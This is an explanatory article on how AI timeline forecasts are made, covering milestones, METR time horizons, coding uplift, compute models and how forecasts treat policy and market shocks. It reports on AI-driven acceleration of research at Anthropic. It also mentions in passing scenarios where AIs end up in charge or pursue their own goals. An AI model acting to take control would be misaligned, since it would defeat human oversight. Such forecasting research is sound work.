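# How AI Timeline Forecasts Are Made and How They Treat Policy and Market Shocks

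## What an AI timeline forecast states

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as writing all of a company's software or outperforming people at every kind of desk work. Researchers have published such estimates for decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI with broadly human abilities would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. The document describes a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. The group has since revised the model several times. AI companies, academics and forecasting platforms also publish estimates, with dates ranging from the next year or two to the next century.

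Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology. Forecasters also predict dates for different events and make different assumptions about what governments, companies and investors will do. A government could forbid large training runs, or investors could stop paying for data centres. Either would break the trends that most forecasters extend, and a reader who sees only a date cannot tell whether the forecaster allowed for that.

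### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast states a milestone (the event being forecast), a probability distribution over dates, the median of that distribution, the condition the forecaster assumes, and the date of the forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes all five. Eli Lifland's milestone is an AI that takes over a company's coding. He gives it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 (the median) and 90% by October 2070, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The post appeared on August 16, 2026.

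The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, which is January 2030 in Lifland's forecast. It does not show how widely the forecast is spread. Lifland's 10% date is about two and a half years before his median, and his 90% date is almost 41 years after it. Forecasts like this usually have a longer tail on the late side, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but an obstacle could delay it by decades. In the same post, Kokotajlo puts his 90% date at April 2030, three months after Lifland's median, so the two disagree far more about how late the milestone could arrive than about how early.

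The median is also different from the most probable date. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. In the single course of events he finds most likely, such AI arrives in 2031. He holds both views, and they don't contradict each other.

The date of a forecast matters because forecasters change their minds quickly. In the autumn of 2026, Lifland moved his median forecast for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, according to a post of his that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog, thezvi.

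Forecasters seldom publish exactly what their method produces. The baseline is the forecast they get by continuing a trend, running a model or polling people. An adjustment is a correction to that baseline for something it leaves out. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model, with Lifland's parameter values, produced a median of late 2030 for the automation of coding, but Lifland published mid-2032. He added time mostly for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for the chance that training data would run short.

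### Milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the milestone people name most often, and its definition varies the most. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term in its own work for this reason. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. That prediction was too vague to be proved right or wrong, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out a more precise version.

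Transformative AI is a milestone defined by AI's effects on the world. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which many later forecasters built on, defined it as AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Other writers use different thresholds, and CFG's think-tank report *Beyond the AI Hype* collects definitions that start at a modest reorganisation of a few industries.

Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that can do every task better than people, without human help.

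The AI Futures Project uses a ladder of narrower milestones, and three of them recur in what follows:

- An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can take over all the work of AI research. Besides coding, that requires what the group calls research taste: skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and interpreting the results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the threshold roughly where a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
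- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

Changing the milestone can move a forecast's date by years even when nothing else changes. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the automation of every human occupation. A newspaper could report either figure as "when experts expect human-level AI". Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that outperform people at every task should in principle be able to do every occupation, and a respondent who thought it through would give the two questions similar dates. Most of the 69-year gap probably comes from what the two wordings bring to mind.

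Mowshowitz, also on thezvi, lists other events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines: the first visible impact on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, AIs being plainly in charge, and human extinction. Someone who thinks an SAR is likely in 2027 may still expect some of these events to happen decades later or never.

### Measures of progress

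Forecasters cannot directly observe how far away an AC or an SAR is, so they track quantities they can measure and guess what value corresponds to each milestone.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series. In early 2026, the longest horizon it had measured was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours for 50% success on software tasks, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member. The figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's task set, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check, and two or three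 times shorter on a random sample of work inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI and Google data that horizons on real work are much shorter than the benchmark figures and grow more slowly.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points and its growth at 15 points a year. A combined score depends less on the quirks of any one test, but a score of 161 has no everyday meaning, unlike "five hours of an engineer's work".

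Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a company trains with four times as much computation as before, using algorithms that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute grows eightfold. Judging whether results are the same requires some test of ability, so effective compute always depends on a capability measure, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* points out.

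Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. At an uplift of 2, they finish in one day what would otherwise take two. Estimates vary widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026.

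Faster workers do not speed up research in proportion, because experiments also need chips. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic. Staff with access to the strongest internal model judged themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Since October 2025, benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate. Staff may have overestimated their productivity, but even a large correction would leave a wide gap between the two numbers.

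### Three ways to treat a shock

A shock is a large change in policy or markets that breaks a trend. A deliberate slowdown, or pacing, is when companies or governments choose to develop AI more slowly than they could. An investment crash is a shock that nobody chooses, so assuming "no deliberate slowdown" does not rule out a crash.

Even if everyone agrees on what AGI means, the forecast "AGI by 2030, 50%" can mean three different things.

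An AI timeline forecast may be conditional, meaning that it predicts what happens if a stated condition holds. An example is "If nobody slows development, there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030." The forecaster assumes that no slowdown occurs and doesn't estimate how likely one is. If governments impose a pause in 2028 and 2030 passes without AGI, the forecast was neither right nor wrong, because its condition was not met.

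It may be an unconditional forecast, which covers everything that could happen, with each possible shock weighted by its probability. Say the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious pause before 2030, and a 10% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 in spite of one. Someone whose conditional figure is 50% then arrives at an unconditional figure of

0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.38.

Conversely, a forecaster who holds the same views about a pause but means 50% unconditionally must think that AGI by 2030 has a 67% chance if no pause comes, since (0.50 − 0.03) / 0.7 ≈ 0.67. Two forecasters can therefore publish the same sentence even though their estimates for AGI by 2030 without a pause differ by 17 percentage points.

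A real calculation is harder than this one because the chance of a shock depends on the speed of progress. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timelines behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that longer timelines give governments more opportunities to intervene before AI becomes dangerously capable. If so, a shock would mostly delay dates that were already late. But rapid progress could instead alarm governments into acting, in which case the shock would delay the early dates.

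The sentence may also come from a scenario, a detailed story of one possible future. The writer had to choose a year for AGI to arrive, and the 50% can at most mean that 2030 is the writer's median date. It cannot be the probability of the whole story. A plot with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of happening as written. AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) gives an estimate of "maybe 10% or 20%" for just one detail of *AI 2027*, the exact goal that its AI ends up with. In a scenario, a shock is an event in the plot. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises one such event, in which the American government takes notice of the technology in early 2027 and gives the AI companies a role similar to that of defence contractors. The scenario shows how such an intervention might unfold, but not how probable it is.

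### What a shock hits

Shocks affect different inputs, and therefore different parts of a forecast. An export control limits the chips a country can buy. US restrictions on sales to China in late 2022 made training harder for Chinese companies, but the AC milestone concerns the leading AI company, so a forecaster who expects that company to be American could leave the date unchanged. An investment crash reduces funding, but its effect on capability would probably lag, since companies can keep running the data centres they have already paid for after they stop ordering new ones. A shortage of electricity, or a local refusal to connect new sites to the grid, leaves companies with chips they cannot power.

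Limits on all three of these inputs can also tighten gradually. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists chip production, investment and energy among the limits that could slow the growth of inputs within a few years. A forecaster who projects slower growth for that reason has accounted for a foreseeable limit but not for a sudden break in the trend.

Policy can most directly target permission to train AI models. A pause on large training runs immediately stops training computation from growing, but researchers may keep improving algorithms unless the pause also covers that work.

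A company can have an AI capability long before anyone outside the company is permitted to use it. In June 2026, the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026). Such an order stops customers from using a model, but the company still has it. Companies also commonly withhold models without an order. For example, the systems behind the productivity figures in METR's investigation were internal models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released.

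A forecast therefore needs to separate the capability date from the deployment date, when people use AI for the work in question. Alexander, for example, defines a "diffusion gap" between the time when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the time when it does half of them. He gives a 50% chance that the gap lasts less than ten years, and almost all the probability he puts on a longer gap comes from regulation. But he estimates that regulation delayed Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, by only about five years, and he thinks some kinds of work will need no government approval.

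Limits on deployment can still slow capability indirectly. Sales help pay for chips, so a company barred from selling its best model has less to spend on the next one. A ban that also covered internal use would take away tools the company's researchers now work with. A short ban on sales alone should have little effect on chip spending or research tools, so it would hardly delay an Automated Coder, which a company could build and use without releasing it. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has to change the economy, so it could not arrive until the ban ended.

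## Baselines that extend a capability trend

The quickest way to get a baseline is to take a measure of AI ability that has grown steadily and assume that it keeps growing at the same rate. The forecaster chooses a measure, fits a growth rate to its past values, decides which value stands for the milestone, and solves for the date. If the measure grows exponentially, the last step takes one line:

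t = d × log2(target / present value)

Here t is the time until the milestone and d is the doubling time. The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings between the present value and the target. A measure that must go from 10 today to 80 needs three doublings, which take 18 months at six months each. Forecasters who use this method disagree only about the inputs to the formula.

### Extending the time horizon

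Forecasters extend METR's time horizon more often than any other measure, partly because it covers so many years. Models usually master a benchmark soon after it appears, and their scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. In 2025 METR got around this by putting tasks from three benchmarks on one scale, with each task's difficulty measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The easiest tasks were 66 single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest included research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. For each model, METR then fitted a curve of success rate against task length and read off the time horizon, which is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

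On a logarithmic chart, these horizons lie close to a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. The slope depends on where the line starts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These figures imply a doubling time of a little over six months from GPT-4 to o1 and less than three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6.

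METR fits its line to many models, but it still has to choose which period to fit. It originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. It noted at the time that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, though only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, dropped flawed ones and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Other estimates from 2026 are closer to four months.

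Suppose the milestone is an AI that completes a month-long software task half the time. A working month is about 167 hours, so a horizon of 16 hours would have to double about 3.4 times (log2(167 / 16)) to reach it.

| Doubling time | Time from 16 hours to one working month |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 301 days (10 months) |
| 4 months | 13.5 months |
| 207 days (roughly METR's original estimate) | 700 days (23 months) |

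The starting value is also uncertain. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because it can only estimate a model's horizon precisely if the model fails enough of the harder ones. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee reports that the confidence interval around its estimated 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings, which is wider than the gap between 16 hours and a working month. Fitting a line through many models averages out some of this noise, but the measurements are noisiest for the newest models, which are the ones needed to tell whether the trend has steepened.

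No one knows which time horizon corresponds to a milestone such as the Automated Coder, and the AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon does. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas much of an engineer's work depends on other people and on goals that change. Second Thoughts concludes that METR's 2025 study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

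Naam also objects that, in OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI, the horizon on their work at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. This slower growth matters more than the shortness of real-work horizons. If the horizon on real work were always a tenth of the benchmark figure, reaching a given horizon would take 3.3 extra doublings, or about 13 months at four months each. If it also doubled half as fast, the entire wait would be twice as long. However, four months of data from one company can't establish a growth rate, and Naam had no comparable figures from Anthropic.

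The fast recent trend could also end for a technical reason. Companies have been using a growing share of their computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. While that share was small, the computation used for reinforcement learning could grow much faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the trend will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computation.

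### Extending coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simpler extrapolation based on coding uplift. It has three parameters: the uplift today, the doubling time of (uplift − 1), and the uplift at which an AI counts as an Automated Coder. The subtraction is there because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help at all. The formula becomes

t = d × log2((target − 1) / (present − 1)).

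Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the AC. The calculation doubles uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19 / 1), or about 4.25, doublings, so the AC is about 21 months away, in about May 2028.

The group prefers this method mainly because its target is less uncertain than a time-horizon target. The group's full AI Futures Model, which simulates the inputs to AI research, has a median uplift of 32 at the AC. Using 32 instead of 20 in the simple formula adds only three and a half months to the forecast. With time horizons, one forecaster might choose a target of one month and another ten years, a difference of about seven doublings.

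The present value matters more. METR's study of coding uplift found at most 1.2, and starting there gives 33 months. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in April 2026, which gives 13 months. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, tried to estimate the value from output instead of opinion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research output did not necessarily rise as much. Using several standard economic models, Kwa found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

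Kokotajlo's doubling time comes partly from the same staff surveys. Staff's estimate of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so (uplift − 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The later survey came after Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. He lengthened this to five months, partly out of deference to researchers who felt progress was slower. The growth rate is unaffected if staff always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor, but it is too high if they became more enthusiastic over those seven months.

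*My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, gives a lower estimate of uplift. It puts the speed-up of research engineering at about 1.4x at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time of writing. If that rise took about three months, (uplift − 1) was doubling roughly every five months, the same rate Kokotajlo uses.

### Extending revenue

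The AI Futures Project's third method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. The group fits revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index and finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. It then guesses how much a company would earn when it first had an AC, and works out when revenue will reach that figure.

If ECI kept rising at its recent pace of 15 points a year, revenue would keep growing tenfold annually. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow and use a current rate of five to seven times a year. If the AC corresponded to ten times today's revenue, reaching it would take a year at tenfold annual growth and about 15 months at sixfold.

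Revenue is easy to measure, but it reflects ability only indirectly. A company can earn more by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers or by raising its margins. It can also lose revenue without its models getting worse, for instance if customers cut their budgets in a recession or a government bars it from selling its best model.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for the AC, even though he had guessed the parameters before anyone calculated the results. This made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence, since the methods could easily have produced dates many years apart, but one person chose all the parameters, and the group says it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views. Lifland had already seen results from the simple uplift model when he set his own uplift parameters.

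The three methods also share most of their calculations. In the full model, each method only determines how much effective compute an AC requires. The same projection of chips, staff and algorithms then determines when a company will have that much, so an error in that projection would move all three dates in the same direction. An investment crash would do the same, because it would slow the growth of compute and therefore of horizons and uplift, and revenue would probably be lower too.

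### Curves that steepen

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the trend is superexponential, and small changes in assumptions can greatly change the forecast.

The timeline model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 shows how. It forecast a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the AC, and one of its two methods extended METR's time horizons. The forecasters gave a little under half of the probability to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes d, the total is

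d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d.

An infinite number of doublings therefore takes ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

There is a reasonable argument for a faster-than-exponential curve. Someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, so later doublings of the time horizon may be easier than earlier ones. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would also have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

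In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of the model. One of its main points was that the superexponential curve barely depended on how capable AI was at the time. The effect is easy to reproduce. On a superexponential curve with a first doubling of four months, an AI with a 15-minute horizon reaches a horizon of one working month after 25 months. An AI that starts with a horizon a million times shorter gets there after 38 months. On an ordinary exponential with four-month doublings, the same reduction would add almost seven years. titotal also objected that the curve did not match the horizons METR had measured in earlier years.

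Lifland, replying for the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended superexponential growth as plausible. His personal median had already been 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

The example of the million-times-weaker AI shows that the result came almost entirely from the first doubling time and the 10% reduction. It is not a strong objection by itself, because anyone faced with such an AI would have chosen a different first doubling time. But METR's data could not establish the 10% reduction, and the AI Futures Project now lists disagreement over how superexponential the curve is as one of the main weaknesses of forecasting from time horizons. The project expects coding uplift to accelerate somewhat too, but the choice of curve matters less for that forecast because the target is only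 a few doublings away.

### Whether progress has already accelerated

If growth has recently sped up, using an old doubling time will produce dates that are too late, but refitting the trend to a few months of unusually fast growth may produce dates that are too early.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress has sped up by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and comparing how well each predicts data left out of the fit. This guards against choosing a flexible curve merely because it follows past data closely. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If reasoning models raised the growth rate once, a forecaster should use the new rate as a constant. A superexponential curve is appropriate only if the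 growth rate keeps rising.

One model that is ahead of trend isn't enough to show whether progress has accelerated or only jumped once. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers three reasons why Anthropic's Mythos was ahead of trend on coding. The result may have been a fluke, Anthropic may have been catching up after lagging on the ECI, or it may have increased training computation by an unusual amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. A jump in size brings future progress forward, but Anthropic can't repeat it with every model.

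The most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on November 5. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it received. It includes benchmark scores of unreleased models, training computation, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

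METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It estimated that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A milestone that was 24 months away at the old rate would be about 13 months away at the new one, and the confidence interval implies a range of roughly 9 to 16 months. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

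METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees mostly used AI as an assistant and did not leave it to do research alone. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the informal polls behind the staff's 12-fold productivity figure very weak evidence.

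Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the uplift to researchers must nevertheless be large. She works at METR but had no part in the study. Effective compute depends on both algorithms and training computation. If growth in training computation has not sped up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to be twice as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, so she guesses that the necessary uplift is now about tenfold.

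Cotra's estimate is close to the 12 that the staff reported and far above the coding uplift of 2 that Kokotajlo used in August. Her estimate covers all research labour, so the quantities aren't identical. It also depends on the assumed balance between labour and experiments and on METR's attribution of the acceleration to AI. Its closeness to the staff's figure adds little support, because METR considered the staff polls weak evidence.

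The estimate of 1.9 depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says the figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR also warns that the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, further automation of research could push future figures above 1.9.

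Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The public report includes the AECI analysis, but the reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI are redacted, so a forecaster who uses that number is relying on METR's judgement.

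The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explains the faster growth differently. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the industry's best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, mostly because of OpenAI's models. The growth rate of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the two doublings do not add up to a fourfold increase in the industry's pace. Anthropic may have sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

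Anthropic may have been catching up on a training method, which is consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up, its progress should now continue at a steady, faster rate. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, the rate should continue to rise. One year of scores is too little to tell which explanation is right, and most of the evidence that persuaded METR is unavailable.

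### Trends fitted to released models

METR's figure was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 that Anthropic had published shortly before in its documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR explained that its calculation included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that these models matter more than the small change in the estimate suggests. He says that one could still believe, from the released models alone, that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying growth rate had not changed, but that the unreleased models make this much harder to believe.

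A trend fitted to released models can miss a change that is already visible inside a company, because models are released some time after they are developed. While growth and release delays are both steady, this is only a small problem, because the public trend has the right slope and runs a few months late. When growth accelerates, outsiders see the new slope only after the models come out. If a government restricts releases, or a company holds its models back for longer, public scores will level off even though internal capability keeps rising. Someone watching those scores could conclude that AI development had slowed when only deployment had.

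A forecaster who adds internal models to a trend needs to date all models the same way. Models finish training before they are released, so dating old models by their release and new ones by the end of training makes recent progress look faster than it was.

The choice of data also matters for safety policy, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI plausibly explains the increase. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the public version understated the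 acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What a fitted trend contains

The formula at the start of this section has no term for money or law, but the doubling time reflects both. AI companies spent more on chips in almost every year that METR's series covers, and the US government put few restrictions on training new models. Even in 2026, the Trump administration was encouraging companies to police themselves on safety, as KSL notes. Extending the trend assumes that restrictions stay few and that spending keeps growing. If spending stayed flat, training computation would grow more slowly, and the time horizon probably would too.

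The starting year also affects what level of investment the trend reflects. METR's 89-day doubling time is based on models released since 2024, during an investment boom, while the seven-month estimate also covers years when companies spent far less.

METR's chart has influenced investment. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the chart's line rising. Investors who see the line rise may pay for more of the computation that pushes it higher. If the line flattened, even just because METR had run out of hard tasks, some investors might withdraw and slow real progress.

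A forecaster can include a shock in the formula by changing the doubling time. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, and six months from now a policy or a market crash lengthens the doubling time to eight months. The horizon completes 1.5 doublings before the shock and needs another 15 months for the remaining 1.9, so it reaches one working month after 21 months instead of 13.5. The eight-month figure is invented, and forecasters can't estimate a real one from METR's series because it includes no long pause in frontier training and no collapse in AI investment.

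## Baselines from models of compute and research

A fitted trend combines the effects of money, chips, staff and ideas in a single growth rate. Some forecasters model these causes separately. They estimate how much computation a milestone needs, project how much companies will be able to buy and how fast algorithms will improve, and calculate when supply will meet the requirement. Because spending is a separate term in these models, forecasters can adjust it to account for a market crash or a tax.

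### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. One of her anchors was the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, which comes to about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30 if the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ a second. Another was the computation done by all the nervous systems that led to ours through evolution, which she put at around 10⁴¹ operations. Her estimates for using 2020 methods to train a neural network that computes as much per second as a brain fell between these two.

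Cotra spread her probability over these anchors, so her estimate of the required compute was a wide distribution. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model from Epoch AI and draws on her report for a central value of about 3 × 10³⁶ operations and a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

She then projected how much computation the largest training run could use:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

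The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the probability that the requirement does not exceed this product. Cotra chose the path of each term. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached about 1% of the largest economy's output. She set aside outside disruptions, so the path includes no crash. The report's median year was 2050.

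The figures in *GATE* show how much the timeline depends on spending. The paper puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and that number would have to double about 36 times to reach the central requirement. On the paper's trend, training computation doubles about 1.7 times a year. Better algorithms add the equivalent of one more doubling by halving the computation needed for a given result about once a year. At 2.7 doublings a year, reaching the requirement would take about 13 and a half years. Cheaper hardware supplies only about 0.4 of those doublings, and larger budgets supply most of the rest. If budgets stopped growing, about 1.4 doublings a year would remain and the wait would be almost 26 years.

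In this model, a market crash or a tax on training would change spending, and an export control would change operations per dollar. The terms are independent, so a forecaster who lowers spending must also decide whether algorithms would improve more slowly with less money for research.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. One reason was that weaker AI could still attract investment and speed up research, effects the 2020 model did not include.

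### Automation that speeds up research

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built that feedback into a model in 2023. He kept Cotra's approach to estimating the compute needed for AGI, with a median of about 10³⁶ operations, but he let AI take over work gradually before reaching that point. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he divided hardware and software research into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of them and one that can do them all. With a wider gap, AI spends longer as a partial substitute for researchers before it replaces them.

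An equation from the economics of growth turns research into progress. *GATE* uses the same form:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research input)^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. If λ is below 1, doubling the research input less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. When research input grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows λ/φ times as fast. *GATE* cites estimates for this ratio of 1.25 in software and 5.2 in hardware, the latter from Davidson. At the software ratio, if research labour grew by 10% a year, algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 12.5% a year in the long run.

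The ratio also indicates whether automated research would accelerate. If AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so research input rises in proportion to efficiency. The equation then gives a growth rate proportional to efficiency^(λ − φ), which rises over time if λ is greater than φ. The software estimate of 1.25 is just above the threshold ratio of 1. But the calculation assumes that research needs only labour, and a shortage of chips for experiments could easily reverse the result.

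Automation raises investment in Davidson's model too. As AI does more of the world's work, output increases, and AI developers spend a share of that output. The user sets how fast the share grows, with a faster rate once AI has automated enough tasks to attract wider attention. A recession that lowered output would therefore reduce AI spending, but a loss of investor confidence would reduce it only if the user lowered the share. The user could represent a pause on large training runs as a limit on training computation, while chips and algorithms continued to improve.

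With Davidson's own settings, the model forecast AGI in 2040. Computation and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating those inputs gives median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Investment that responds to expected returns

Cotra and Davidson both supplied the rule for how much the world would spend, but in Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), an imaginary planner decides. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research, and divides the available computation between training AI and running it. The planner's choices maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time, with the future discounted at 5% a year.

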